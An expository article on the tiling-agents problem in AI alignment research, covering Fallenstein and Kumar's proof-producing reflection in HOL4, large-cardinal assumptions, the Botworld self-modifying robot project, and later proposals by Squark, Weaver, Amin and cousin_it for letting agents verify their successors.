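The assumption has gone up from t cardinals to t + 1, while the number of updates has stayed the same. To see why the principle holds, suppose that inner HOL proves the installer's statement about v. Choose any t and assume LCA (t+1).

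1. By the definition of LCA, μ is strongly inaccessible and has a smaller subset Q for which LCA t Q holds.
2. The sets smaller than μ give a model of inner HOL, and this model contains a copy of Q.
3. In this model, let the letter μ stand for Q, and let t stand for the number already chosen. Then "LCA t" is true in the model, because the model contains all the subsets and functions needed to confirm that Q is as large as required.
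4. Inner HOL proves "for every t: LCA t → Safe t v", so this statement is true in the model. Therefore "Safe t v" is true there too.
5. "Safe t v" does not mention μ and has the same meaning in the model as outside it, so v really is safe for t updates.

In line 3, the letter μ has a different meaning inside the model. The μ outside the model is too large to belong to it, but a smaller subset of μ, Q, can take its place.

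### Why the initial system is safe

Let v<sub>0</sub> be the initial system. Suppose its designers have verified everything except the installer, so they have proved Safe 0 v<sub>0</sub>. Choose any t and assume LCA (t+1).

1. Before its first update, v<sub>0</sub> keeps the file intact, because Safe 0 v<sub>0</sub> holds.
2. Let v be any version that v<sub>0</sub> can install. The installer accepts v only with a proof of "for every t: LCA t → Safe t v".
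3. By the reflection principle, LCA (t+1) → Safe t v.
4. LCA (t+1) holds by assumption, so v is safe for t updates.
5. So v<sub>0</sub> behaves safely, and every version it can install is safe for t updates. This means that Safe (t+1) v<sub>0</sub> holds.

The designers have now shown that LCA (t+1) implies Safe (t+1) v<sub>0</sub>. They already have Safe 0 v<sub>0</sub>, which covers the remaining case, so they can conclude

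for every t: LCA t → Safe t v<sub>0</sub>

This has the form the installer requires. Trusting the proof about v raised the cardinal count from t to t + 1. But v comes one update after v<sub>0</sub>, so t safe updates for v make t + 1 for v<sub>0</sub>, and the two changes cancel out. In the same way, an agent that uses T<sub>κ</sub> loses one step by trusting its child but regains it because the child acts one step later.

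A programmer can therefore use the same argument to get a new version accepted, such as one that has a faster proof checker but follows the same rule. The programmer verifies the new version's behaviour before any update and then repeats the five lines above. Inner HOL can carry out this argument because the reflection principle is an ordinary theorem of HOL and inner HOL is the same logic. The new version can accept another one in the same way, and every version can use the same logic and rule.

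The reflection principle has to raise the cardinal count. If HOL could prove the principle with LCA t in the conclusion instead of LCA (t+1), it would prove that the installer's statement about v is true whenever it is provable. By Löb's theorem, HOL would then prove the installer's statement for every version v, including one that erases the whole disk.

### Zero, one and two updates

Suppose v<sub>0</sub> installs v<sub>1</sub>, which later installs v<sub>2</sub>, and all three follow the installer's rule.

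For t = 0, the designers assume only that ind fits inside μ. They want to know that v<sub>0</sub> keeps the file intact until v<sub>1</sub> replaces it. They have already verified this by examining v<sub>0</sub>'s program, so they don't need the reflection principle.

For t = 1, they assume that μ is strongly inaccessible and has a smaller subset Q that is large enough for ind. They also want to know that v<sub>1</sub> keeps the file intact until v<sub>2</sub> replaces it. In the model built from μ, the symbol μ stands for Q, and LCA 0 is true. The proof that came with v<sub>1</sub> therefore gives Safe 0 v<sub>1</sub>, which is what they need, but it does not yet establish anything about v<sub>2</sub>.

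For t = 2, they assume that Q is strongly inaccessible too, and that it has a smaller subset R with room for ind. LCA 1 is then true in the model when μ stands for Q. The proof about v<sub>1</sub> gives Safe 1 v<sub>1</sub>, which covers v<sub>1</sub> and whatever it installs, including v<sub>2</sub>. Repeating the construction inside the model shows why v<sub>2</sub> is safe. The sets smaller than Q give a second model, in which μ stands for R and LCA 0 is true. In that model, the proof that came with v<sub>2</sub> gives Safe 0 v<sub>2</sub>.

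| Updates covered | Strongly inaccessible cardinals | What the proof about v<sub>1</sub> gives | What the proof about v<sub>2</sub> gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | not needed | not needed |
| 1 | μ | Safe 0 v<sub>1</sub>, from LCA 0 | not needed |
| 2 | μ and Q | Safe 1 v<sub>1</sub>, from LCA 1 | Safe 0 v<sub>2</sub>, from LCA 0 |

The proofs are the same in every row, but the designers interpret them in a different structure each time. According to Fallenstein and Kumar, the name "model polymorphism" comes roughly from this, because their argument may construct a slightly different model for each value of t. One proof makes sense in all these models, just as one definition of the function id makes sense for many types.

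### What an outsider must accept

The theorem about v<sub>0</sub> is conditional. An outsider who wants to conclude that v<sub>0</sub> is safe for ten updates must accept LCA 10. To conclude that it is safe for any number of updates, the outsider must accept LCA t for every t.

Suppose version w never overwrites the file itself, but its installer accepts anything. Safe 0 w is true, but Safe 1 w is false, because w could install a version that overwrites the file. A proof of "for every t: LCA t → Safe t w" would therefore also prove that LCA 1 is false. So v<sub>0</sub> can accept w only if HOL can refute LCA 1, which is impossible if a strongly inaccessible cardinal larger than ind exists. If the danger in w appeared only at the fifth update, v<sub>0</sub> could accept w only if HOL could refute LCA 5. The danger could appear at any update, so the outsider has to rule out a refutation of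 LCA t for every t.

For a single set μ, accepting LCA t for every t means accepting that μ is strongly inaccessible and has infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals below it. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that a Mahlo cardinal is more than sufficient. They describe a Mahlo cardinal M as a strongly inaccessible cardinal with M strongly inaccessible cardinals below it, although the usual definition is stricter. In ZFC plus the assumption that a Mahlo cardinal exists, we can construct a model of HOL in which LCA t holds for every t.

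They defend the assumption by noting that it is not uncommon in set theory and that researchers have also used it to justify certain definitions in type theory. Set theorists have a more direct argument for large cardinals. They hold that the universe of all sets is too vast for any property to single it out, so whatever is true of the whole universe is already true of some set-sized initial part of it. These principles are also called reflection principles, although they concern sets instead of proofs, and some versions imply that inaccessible and Mahlo cardinals exist. Bagaria (2023), in *Large cardinals as principles of structural reflection*, reports that many authors think any justification of large cardinals from the concept of set itself should rest on stronger forms of these principles. Someone who doesn't share this picture of sets has less reason to accept the guarantee.

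An outsider needs to assume much less to trust T<sub>κ</sub>. If its base theory is PA, ZFC can prove that all its theorems are true whichever natural number κ stands for. If its base theory is ZFC, assuming one strongly inaccessible cardinal is enough to prove this. Model polymorphism uses another cardinal for each update, even though a single cardinal provides far more strength than one step up the finite tower of theories, but it works in HOL without modification.

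### An ordinary variable in place of κ

In "for every t: LCA t → Safe t v", t is an ordinary variable, so anyone who has proved the statement can replace t with any number. Replacing t with 5 gives the statement that v is safe for five updates if LCA 5 holds. In a theorem of T<sub>κ</sub>, however, only someone reasoning from outside T<sub>κ</sub> can replace κ with 5.

An agent that uses T<sub>κ</sub> could not learn from any mathematical discovery whether κ is at least 5. LCA 5, however, is a claim about which sets exist. Mathematicians can argue for it, and they could discover that it leads to a contradiction. LCA t would then be false for every t ≥ 5, and the theorem about v<sub>0</sub> would guarantee safety for at most four updates. The soundness proof for T<sub>κ</sub> does not have this risk, because it covers every natural number once the outsider accepts the base theory.

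The designers could also accept LCA 5 and add it to outer HOL as an axiom. They could then prove outright that v<sub>0</sub> is safe for five updates. But if they also let the installer accept proofs that use the new axiom, they could trust those proofs only if they had a model in which LCA 5 is true. To get such a model by this method, they would need LCA 6.

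## The HOL4 implementation: what was built and what was not

The argument for the installer depends on the claim that "Safe t v" has the same meaning in the model as outside it. On paper, one sentence is enough for this claim, but a theorem prover requires a proof that covers every symbol in the definition of Safe. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote programs that construct such proofs in HOL4, a theorem prover for higher-order logic.

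MIRI gave a practical reason for the project. Few people had modelled a verification system inside itself, and Fallenstein thought purely mathematical work could leave researchers with a poor sense of where the engineering difficulties lie.

### Copying objects into a universe of sets

Inner HOL represents a formula as a tree of symbols. Fallenstein and Kumar's main example is Suc x, where the function Suc adds one to a number. The tree for Suc x has a node for applying a function to an argument, with the constant named "Suc" and the variable named "x" below it, each labelled with its type. A function written in ML, HOL4's programming language, converts terms of outer HOL into such trees.

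A tree is only text. A semantics gives it meaning by taking a universe of sets, μ, and assigning a set to each type and an element of that set to each term. The type of truth values gets a set with two elements, True and False. A function becomes a set of pairs that match each input with its output. Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* used a semantics of this kind to verify a detailed model of a HOL prover's core, a program of about 400 lines. The model left out the rules for making definitions, which Kumar and other colleagues later added.

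The missing piece was a link between the objects of outer HOL, such as the number 4, and the sets in μ that stand for them. Fallenstein and Kumar call this link to_inner. For each type, it matches the objects of that type one to one with the elements of some set in μ. It picks this matching with a HOL operator that returns an arbitrary object with a given property, if one exists, so the definition doesn't settle which set stands for 4. Any one-to-one matching is enough, because different numbers then have different sets, and each number can be recovered from its set. Truth values and functions need separate treatment, since the semantics already fixes which sets stand for them.

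The map cannot copy μ itself. If it could, some set x in μ would have as many elements as there are sets in μ. But every subset of x is also a set in μ, and by Cantor's theorem a set always has more subsets than elements. So μ would contain more sets than x has elements, which contradicts the assumption. The same problem affects anything that depends on μ, so the reflection principle excludes statements that mention μ.

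### A certificate for Suc x

Given a term of outer HOL, Fallenstein and Kumar's program proves a theorem that connects the meaning of the term's tree with the term itself. They call it a certificate theorem. For Suc x, its conclusion is

meaning of the tree for "Suc x" = to_inner (Suc x)

For example, suppose to_inner sends the numbers 0, 1, 2, ... to the sets a<sub>0</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>, ..., and x is 3. Inside the model, the variable "x" stands for a<sub>3</sub>, and the constant "Suc" stands for the set of pairs (a<sub>0</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>), (a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>), (a<sub>2</sub>, a<sub>3</sub>) and so on. Looking up a<sub>3</sub> in these pairs gives a<sub>4</sub>. Outside the model, Suc 3 is 4, which to_inner also sends to a<sub>4</sub>.

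The calculation works only if the model interprets the symbols in the right way, so the certificate theorem has assumptions:

- The sets in μ obey the axioms of set theory, and the inner theory is well formed.
- For numbers, to_inner really is a one-to-one matching with the elements of some set.
- The type of numbers and the constant "Suc" have the same form in inner HOL as in outer HOL.
- The model interprets the type of numbers as the set of copied numbers, and "Suc" as the copied function.
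- The variable "x" stands for the copy of x.

The program builds certificates from the bottom of the tree upwards, starting with the individual symbols. When it reaches a function f applied to an argument y, it already has a certificate for each. A general theorem lets it combine them, because looking up the copy of y in the copy of f gives the copy of f(y). For Suc (Suc x), for example, the program would use the certificate for Suc x as the argument's certificate.

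### Building a model that satisfies the assumptions

A model of inner HOL only has to satisfy the axioms, so it could interpret numbers as sets unrelated to the ones to_inner uses. The certificate for Suc x would then be useless. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore construct a particular model, the reflective model, in which the assumptions hold.

HOL4's library defines the natural numbers and Suc from simpler things, as neither is built into HOL. The user gives the program a list of the definitions that a formula relies on, and the program repeats them in inner HOL. It starts with a model of the basic logic and, for each definition, changes the interpretation so that the new symbol stands for the copy of its counterpart in outer HOL.

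Each change could break the model, because a definition adds axioms that the model must satisfy. For example, the axioms for Suc must still hold after the program assigns a meaning to "Suc". They are true in outer HOL, where the library contains the same definition, and a certificate theorem for each axiom transfers its truth to the model. The program does not support axioms that a user adds without a definition, since those may be false.

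MIRI reported that Fallenstein and Kumar met difficulties that were not obvious from the earlier theory, and that the most important ones came from HOL's own polymorphism. In HOL, as in the programming languages that inspired Fallenstein's name for the κ construction, one constant can have many types. For example, HOL4 has a constant that names an arbitrary object of each type. Suppose it names 7 for numbers and the empty list for lists. If to_inner copied numbers and lists into the same set, the model would have to give this constant two different values on that set. To prevent this, to_inner tags every copy with the type of the original. The program also limits the work by fixing a polymorphic constant's meaning only at the finitely many types the formula needs.

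All this takes about 1,800 lines of ML, together with about 1,000 lines of proof script about the modified models.

### One cardinal in place of the axioms of set theory

The earlier soundness proof for inner HOL assumed that μ has a membership relation satisfying a list of set-theoretic axioms. Anyone who relied on the proof had to check that the list was right. Fallenstein and Kumar proved in HOL4 that such a relation exists if μ is strongly inaccessible, a condition that set theorists have long studied.

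Their main lemma is that a strongly inaccessible μ has exactly as many elements as it has subsets smaller than itself. Each element can therefore name one smaller subset, and "a belongs to b" can mean that a lies in the subset that b names. The three conditions in the definition of strongly inaccessible then give the axioms of power set, union and infinity. If a set is smaller than μ, so is its collection of subsets, which therefore also has a name. The condition on unions works in the same way. Because μ is uncountable, some infinite subsets are small enough to have names.

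Fallenstein and Kumar acknowledge that this assumes more than HOL needs, since ZFC can construct a model of HOL without any inaccessible cardinal. They left finding an exactly equivalent assumption to later work because they aimed to show that their formal list of axioms follows from a familiar principle.

### From provable inside to true outside

The proof of the reflection principle uses the certificate theorem. If inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in the reflective model, so the meaning of its tree is the set True. By the certificate theorem, that meaning is also the copy of φ's truth value in outer HOL. Only the truth value "true" has True as its copy, so φ is true in outer HOL.

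Fallenstein and Kumar illustrate this with a simple predicate, in which Safe t v means that v is not t + 1. "Safe t 0 for every t" is true because 0 does not come after any number, while "Safe t 3 for every t" is false because t could be 2. The program can prove the reflection principle for both statements. For the false one, the principle implies that if the large cardinal exists, inner HOL does not prove the statement.

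The installer must handle every possible version v, so a separate principle for each number would not be enough. Fallenstein and Kumar define a function that turns the value of v into the corresponding numeral inside the quoted formula. A single theorem then covers every v, much as the variable in the axioms of T<sub>κ</sub> lets an agent reason about all its child's actions at once.

The program proves a new theorem for each formula φ that a user supplies, and HOL4 checks every step of the proof. This is why the paper's title calls the method "proof-producing". No single theorem in HOL4 covers every φ, because it would have to define truth for all of HOL's formulas within HOL, which is impossible.

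### What HOL4 checked

The program also proves the iterable principle, in which trust in a proof raises the cardinal count from t to t + 1. It can do this for any predicate Safe t v without type variables.

Fallenstein and Kumar did not verify an operating system in HOL4. They wrote no installer and did not formally define what it means for a system to keep a file intact through t updates. In the machine-checked theorem, Safe is a placeholder, and the argument that the initial system v<sub>0</sub> is safe appears only in the paper's prose. They left building a self-modifying, self-verifying system to future work.

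Fallenstein and Kumar also suggested using the method for a theorem prover that can accept replacements for its own proof checker. The existing prover Milawa does this if the user proves that the new checker accepts only statements that the old one could prove. Their approach would instead require a proof that every statement the new checker accepts is true. A new checker could then prove more than the old one, but the prover would need a reflection principle to justify the change.

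### A robot that rewrites itself

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, funded the next stage. Its *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* lists a recommended grant of $36,750, with Kumar as the primary investigator. The solutions to the problem of self-trust then existed only as proofs on paper, and the project was to implement toy agents that used them.

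The agents were to run in Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots can build, inspect and destroy one another. They can also reprogram one another, because each robot's program is part of the world. MIRI's *Botworld* contrasts this with the usual models of artificial intelligence, in which the agent is outside its environment and exchanges only inputs and outputs with it.

In slides with the same title as the grant, Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) describe the task as building a robot that turns itself into a provably safe robot of the same design. "Safe" could mean, for example, that a certain robot survives. The robot follows Fallenstein and Soares's design, in which it checks proofs from an untrusted suggester. In a version of the slides for a workshop in Obergurgl, Austria, each option consists of a command for the present round and a program for the next, so every decision includes choosing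 a successor. The robot's default program produces one option, and the suggester proposes another.

To compare the two options, the robot needs a description of the world that leaves out its own choice. Kumar and Fallenstein represent this as a Botworld state with a hole where the robot's command belongs. Filling the hole with each option gives the two futures that the theorem compares. The slides also use the name "model polymorphism" for the κ axiom of T<sub>κ</sub>, although the library they describe counts large cardinals.

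The January 2017 slides list how far each part had got:

| Part | State in January 2017 |
|---|---|
| CakeML, a programming language with a verified implementation, in which the robots' programs run | available |
| Candle, a theorem prover verified down to its code | in progress |
| Library for model polymorphism | in progress |
| Formal description of Botworld in HOL | written |
| Design of the robot | written |
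| Proof that the design is correct | partial |

Two difficulties delayed the rest of the implementation. The first was how a robot runs its suggester. Kumar and Fallenstein pasted the suggester's code into the robot's program. A more flexible robot would use an instruction that runs any program it receives as data, but a verified implementation of such an instruction was still a research problem.

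The other difficulty was scale. The suggester has to prove theorems about Botworld, so inner HOL needs its own copy of Botworld, the utility function and the machinery for model polymorphism. These bring many definitions, and the running time of the 2015 program grew faster than the number of definitions. Kumar and Fallenstein had begun a second library that assumes definitions as axioms wherever possible. This avoids repeating each definition inside the logic, but it loses the check that repeating it provides.

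By then they had changed the project's aim from building the robot, as proposed, to finding out how far theorem-proving technology was from making it possible. They thought it looked possible but would take more effort than they had expected, about four person-years on top of the more than 25 that had already gone into CakeML and the other tools. A grant of $36,750 could pay for only a small part of that.

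Creighton (2019), in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, interviewed Kumar two years later, when Kumar worked at DeepMind. Kumar called the attempt to prove a theorem about several steps of self-reflection a massive undertaking. The team had built "a lot of the requisite infrastructure" and had a better idea of what a proof and a prototype agent would require. Kumar reported neither a finished theorem nor a working agent. One of the missing tools, the theorem prover Candle, has since become available for download (CakeML, *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*).

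### Modifications that carry their own proofs

Kumar wanted the parent to take over some of the safety reasoning about successors too capable for people to assess directly. Allowing the robot only a few kinds of change that people had approved in advance would have been an easier problem, but Kumar, quoted in *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI* (Creighton, 2019), objected that this avoids the main question.

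In 2026, Amin presented a working system that lies between these two options. It accepts changes that nobody has approved in advance, but each must come with a proof that it satisfies a fixed policy. A person, a search program or a language model may propose a change, and a small trusted checker, which Amin calls a gate, accepts or rejects it.

The example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, whose rule for applying functions can be changed while it runs. One proposed change lets expressions begin with a number, so (2 3 4) evaluates to 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The policy requires programs that already worked to keep their results. For example, (+ 1 2) must still give 3. The change comes with a proof in the theorem prover Lean that it meets this requirement, so the gate accepts it. Another proposed change would double every numerical result. It would make (+ 1 2) give 6, so no valid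 proof exists and the gate rejects it.

As long as the gate stays the same, this system does not need a reflection principle. If every accepted change preserves the earlier results, ordinary induction proves that any sequence of accepted changes does too. Fallenstein and Kumar needed nested cardinals because their installer can approve a new installer. Amin's system also allows changes to a gate's policy, but only through another gate one level up, and the Lean checker remains outside the system, so no gate has to verify its own replacement.

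In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff held that proofs about systems this large needed human guidance, but Amin writes that large language models can now propose modifications together with the proofs. Kumar and Fallenstein's estimate of four person-years predates such tools. Making proofs easier to produce would shorten the work on a Botworld robot, but the robot's proofs about its successors would still need the rising cardinal count, because Löb's theorem applies however an agent finds its proofs.

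## Attempts to lift the step limit: oracles, ordinals and assertibility

An agent that uses T<sub>κ</sub> can prove its successors safe for only κ steps, and the self-updating operating system needs another large cardinal for each additional update. Between 2013 and 2025, several people looked for rules that would let agents pursue goals that have no step limit. Some kept κ and gave the agents more information about it, or let it stand for something larger than a natural number. Others changed what an agent must prove before it hands over to a successor.

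### An oracle that always answers yes

In the lever room, agent A could prove that building B is safe forever if κ > 0, but it could not act on this proof because it can never prove that κ > 0. In 2014 Squark proposed giving each agent an oracle, a black box that answers questions of the form "is κ greater than n?" The agents reason as though κ were a natural number and the oracle always answered correctly, but the oracle actually answers yes to every question.

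An agent with goal G may perform an action b once two things have happened:

- It has found a proof in T<sub>κ</sub> of "if κ > n, then doing b achieves G", for some number n.
- The oracle has answered yes to "is κ greater than n?"

Squark's agents all write their proofs in T<sub>κ</sub>, and the oracle's answers never become axioms. If they did, the agents would be using a stronger theory, whose proofs the soundness axioms would not cover.

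B's rule is A's rule with κ + 1 in place of κ. B takes the oracle's answer about n to concern κ + 1, and also uses κ + 1 in the goal, which can depend on κ because later agents will act on the oracle's answers. This shift makes up for the step that A loses when it relies on B's proofs. Suppose that κ > 0 and that B performs an action b after the oracle answers yes about n.

1. T<sub>κ</sub> proves "if κ + 1 > n, then doing b achieves G", with κ + 1 in place of κ in G.
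2. The extra axiom replaces κ with κ − 1, which turns κ + 1 into κ. So if κ > n, doing b achieves G.
3. The oracle answered yes about n, and A assumes that its answers are correct, so κ > n.
4. B does b, so G comes about.

A must also know that G comes about if B finds no proof and takes its default action. A then has a proof of "if κ > 0, building B achieves G". It asks the oracle whether κ > 0, gets a yes and builds B.

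B can prove in the same way that building C achieves the goal if κ > 0. For B, that condition is the same as κ + 1 > 1, so B asks about 1 where A asked about 0. C asks about 2, and so on. A takes κ to be a natural number, so it concludes that some later agent will get the answer no and fall back on its default, but this never happens with the real oracle.

Every agent in the chain has the same theory, and G needs no deadline. But the agents are wrong about the oracle, because for any natural number κ the correct answer would be "no" from some question onwards.

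This error does no harm for safety goals. Suppose the room caught fire at time 6. By then the agents could have asked only finitely many questions, say none about a number above 9. If κ were 10, the correct answer to all of them would have been "yes". An accurate oracle would then have led the agents to do the same things, and the room would still have caught fire. But A's theorem is true when κ is 10, and it rules out a fire. So no fire starts at time 6, and the same argument works for any other time.

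The button is different, because no finite amount of waiting rules out a later press. Suppose the default is to press. If κ were 10, the agent that asked whether κ > 10 would be told no and would press the button. A's theorem that waiting leads to a press is therefore true when κ is 10, and likewise for every other natural number. With the real oracle, every agent gets a yes and leaves the button to the next, so nobody presses it. Soares suspected this weakness and asked for a worked example. Squark confirmed it and replied that it disappears if the designers use only goals whose failure becomes certain after a finite time.

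### Soares's other objections

Soares first thought that an agent could satisfy the rule trivially by choosing n so large that "κ > n" was false, since "if κ > n, doing b achieves G" would then be true for any action b. Squark answered that the agent needs a proof of the conditional, and that the theory cannot prove, for any particular n, that κ is not greater than n.

Soares also asked how the oracle enters the logic. An axiom that κ is greater than every number would make the theory inconsistent, because κ would then be greater than itself. If the agent could instead prove "κ > n" for each n, but not for all n at once, Soares thought Squark would have reinvented Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's endless chain of theories. Squark replied that the agent never proves "κ > n" and that its program requires a yes from the oracle as well as a proof.

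Squark later conceded part of the point and judged the variant closer to the endless chain than to Fallenstein's construction. Neither the variant nor the chain loses strength from one agent to the next, and both allow endless delay. Squark saw one advantage in the oracle, that it needs no arbitrarily chosen unprovable statement like the chain's condition about set theory.

A third objection was that A has to trust the accuracy of B's physical oracle, and Soares doubted that A could. Squark saw no difficulty as long as B runs on the same hardware as A, with the same oracle. A newly built oracle is harder to validate. Squark thought an agent could validate one up to some finite level of confidence, but did not claim a full solution.

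### Letting κ be an ordinal

Squark's second proposal was meant to correct the agents' false belief that their chain will break down. It let κ be an ordinal, possibly ω or larger. If A established that κ is at least ω, it would know that every later agent gets a yes. If it established that κ is at least ω + 1, it would also know that B will know this. For A to know that all later agents will know it, κ would have to be at least ω + ω.

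Soares objected that the chain would still be finite, because every descending sequence of ordinals ends. Squark answered that no ordinal descends from one agent to the next. Each agent keeps the same κ-axioms and shifts its reading of the oracle by one, as before.

The proposal failed for another reason, which Squark found and added in a note at the top of the post. In the ordinal version, the soundness axioms let the agent replace κ with any smaller ordinal i. Induction over the ordinals shows that these axioms are sound. But line 2 of the argument above needs an i for which i + 1 is κ, so that B's shifted statement becomes a statement about κ itself. If κ is 5, then i is 4. If κ is ω, no such i exists, because every smaller ordinal is a natural number, and adding 1 to it gives another natural number. A can therefore learn what B's action achieves for finite κ, but not for ω.

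No ordinal comes immediately before ω, which makes it a limit ordinal. The agents do not know whether κ is a limit ordinal, so they cannot use "κ − 1". Assuming that κ is, for example, ω + 5 would only postpone the problem, since five steps down lead to ω.

### Fallenstein's Monster

Soares thought that merely replacing natural numbers with ordinals would gain little, but that ordinals could strengthen the technique considerably if used differently. According to Soares, Fallenstein had already formulated such a version. The original construction requires a goal that splits into a separate claim about each time step. The stronger version could also express the goal of getting something done eventually, where the agent may wait a while before fixing a deadline. Similarly, agents in the chain of theories that started from T<sub>ω+2</sub> could delay choosing a finite number but eventually had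 to choose one. Soares added that some goals were still difficult to express, for reasons closely related to endless delay.

Soares wrote up an unpolished form of the technique as *Fallenstein's Monster*, which MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists among the results of a workshop that December. Fallenstein's *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (2013) calls these reports quick and somewhat dirty write-ups, made while the results were fresh. Soares told Squark that further details were coming, but no later title in MIRI's list of publications mentions ordinals.

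### Assertible instead of true

On the first day of the same workshop, the mathematician Nik Weaver gave a tutorial on a reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Parametric polymorphism lets an agent conclude that a provable statement is true, but this uses up one step. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) instead has the agent draw a weaker conclusion, that the statement is "assertible", meaning that a perfect rational justification for it exists.

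Weaver begins with a machine M that may perform an action once it has verified a statement A. M builds an assistant that proves theorems in M's own theory, and the assistant reports a proof of A. M concludes that A is provable, but by Löb's theorem it cannot in general infer A from this. It has to check the assistant's proof line by line, even though it has already concluded that the check will succeed.

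The designers could let M act on "A is provable" as well as on A. But M might instead prove "A is true or A is provable", which gives it good reason to act but is neither of the statements that M may act on. M also can't delete the words "is provable" wherever they occur. PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1". Deleting the references to provability turns this into "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

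Weaver therefore adds a predicate for assertibility to the theory. If A holds, then A is assertible. If A and "if A, then B" are both assertible, so is B. If A(n) is assertible for every number n, then "A(n) for every n" is assertible. The theory has no axiom for inferring A from "A is assertible", because such an axiom would imply that all proofs are sound, including those that use the axiom itself. It also doesn't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

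A version of the liar paradox shows why Weaver leaves these principles out. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible", and suppose that L holds. Then L is assertible by the first principle. This contradicts L, so L does not hold. If assertible statements had to be true, it would follow that L is not assertible. But that is L, so the theory would be inconsistent. Without the requirement that assertible statements be true, the argument stops at "L does not hold".

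A further axiom states that all the other axioms are assertible. With it, the theory can prove that all its theorems are assertible, by showing that each step of reasoning from assertible statements leads to another assertible statement. The theory can also prove that its own consistency is assertible. This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, since the theory cannot conclude from this that it is consistent.

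Assertibility is useful only if false statements are not assertible. Weaver proves that if the base theory is sound, the enlarged theory never proves a false statement of arithmetic, or that such a statement is assertible, or that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on for any finite number of repetitions. Consistency is not enough. If the base theory is PA plus the false axiom "PA proves a contradiction", the enlarged theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

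M then needs one change to its program, which Weaver calls the box rule. Whenever M may act on A, it may also act on "A is assertible". When the assistant reports a proof of A, M concludes that A is assertible and acts. The rule also helps with the hydra game, where PA can prove that the player wins for each height of tree but cannot combine these proofs into one for all heights. An agent with Weaver's axioms can prove that, for each height, "the player wins" is assertible. It follows that "the player wins at every height" is assertible, so the agent may act on it.

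### Weaver's chain of agents

Building an agent that acts is harder than building the assistant, which only thinks, because M must approve all the agent's future judgements at once. Weaver suggests avoiding this by forbidding the second agent to act, or by restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. Weaver also proposes a chain for those who want an agent that acts.

The agents M<sub>1</sub>, M<sub>2</sub>, M<sub>3</sub> and so on all use the same theory, which contains constants κ<sub>1</sub>, κ<sub>2</sub>, κ<sub>3</sub>, ... with the axioms κ<sub>1</sub> = κ<sub>2</sub> + 1, κ<sub>2</sub> = κ<sub>3</sub> + 1, and so on. G is "assertible three times over" if it is assertible that it is assertible that G is assertible. M<sub>1</sub> may perform an action if it proves that G will then be assertible κ<sub>1</sub> times over. M<sub>2</sub> has the same rule with κ<sub>2</sub>,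 M<sub>3</sub> with κ<sub>3</sub>, and so on.

Suppose M<sub>1</sub> knows that M<sub>2</sub> follows its rule and will take some action b. M<sub>1</sub> can then justify activating M<sub>2</sub>.

1. M<sub>2</sub> has a proof of "if M<sub>2</sub> does b, then G is assertible κ<sub>2</sub> times over".
2. Every theorem is assertible, so this conditional is assertible.
3. M<sub>2</sub> does b, so "M<sub>2</sub> does b" is assertible as well.
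4. It is therefore assertible that G is assertible κ<sub>2</sub> times over. In other words, G is assertible κ<sub>2</sub> + 1 times over.
5. κ<sub>2</sub> + 1 is κ<sub>1</sub>, so M<sub>1</sub> has what it needs.

M<sub>2</sub> can activate M<sub>3</sub> in the same way. In T<sub>κ</sub>, trusting a child uses up a step, and the delay before the child acts makes up for it. Here, trusting a child adds a layer of "assertible", and the constants are chosen to allow for it. The later agents seem to have stricter rules, since they must prove G with fewer layers. Weaver argues that the rules are in effect equivalent, because none of the constants has a definite value.

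Any finite number of the axioms about the constants can be true together. For example, κ<sub>1</sub>, κ<sub>2</sub> and κ<sub>3</sub> could be 2, 1 and 0. But no natural numbers satisfy all the axioms, because κ<sub>1</sub> would have to be greater than every natural number. Weaver suggests thinking of κ<sub>1</sub> as an unspecified very large number and calls the system "admittedly nonstandard".

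This weakens the guarantee. Weaver's theorem that false statements are never provably assertible covers any ordinary number of layers, but κ<sub>1</sub> is not an ordinary number. The five lines above also do not depend on what G is. If G is the statement that somebody presses the button, each agent may hand over to the next without anybody ever pressing it.

Weaver sees the same kind of weakness in the two constructions from the 2013 tiling paper, the endless chain and T<sub>κ</sub>. Weaver considers them clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor", and thinks this is probably unavoidable unless someone changes the problem fundamentally. The description fits the endless chain exactly, because its theories have no standard model. It fits T<sub>κ</sub> less well, because T<sub>κ</sub> is sound whatever number κ is. The unusual part of that construction is the goal, which has to contain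 κ.

### Accepting a successor that is no worse

An agent could prove that a successor is at least as safe as the agent itself, instead of proving that the successor is safe. The LessWrong user cousin_it explored this idea in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, using a simpler version of Fallenstein's game. Someone either offers a program X some chocolate or shows it another program Y and asks whether X accepts Y as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on. For simplicity, X can find out whether PA proves any given statement.

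A first attempt is for X to accept Y if PA proves the statement P, "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". This rule makes X accept every program. If PA proves P, then X accepts Y, and since a winner accepts only winners, P is true. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, even when Y refuses chocolate.

The successful rule counts the steps a program takes to lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X always accepts chocolate, and it accepts Y if PA proves that for every n, if X can't lose within n steps, then Y can't either.

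X cannot lose in one step, because it accepts chocolate. If X accepts Y, PA has proved that Y is no worse than X, and PA is sound, so Y cannot lose in one step either. X therefore cannot lose within two steps. Then Y cannot lose within two steps, so X cannot lose within three, and so on. X accepts itself, since it is no worse than itself, and it accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner.

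Löb's theorem does not apply here, so the earlier trouble does not return. Suppose PA proves that Y meets the condition. X then accepts Y, so if X can't lose within n + 1 steps, Y can't lose within n. But the condition requires that Y can't lose within n steps if X can't lose within n. The reasoning therefore falls one step short of the condition, just as the axioms of T<sub>κ</sub> give a provable statement only for κ − 1.

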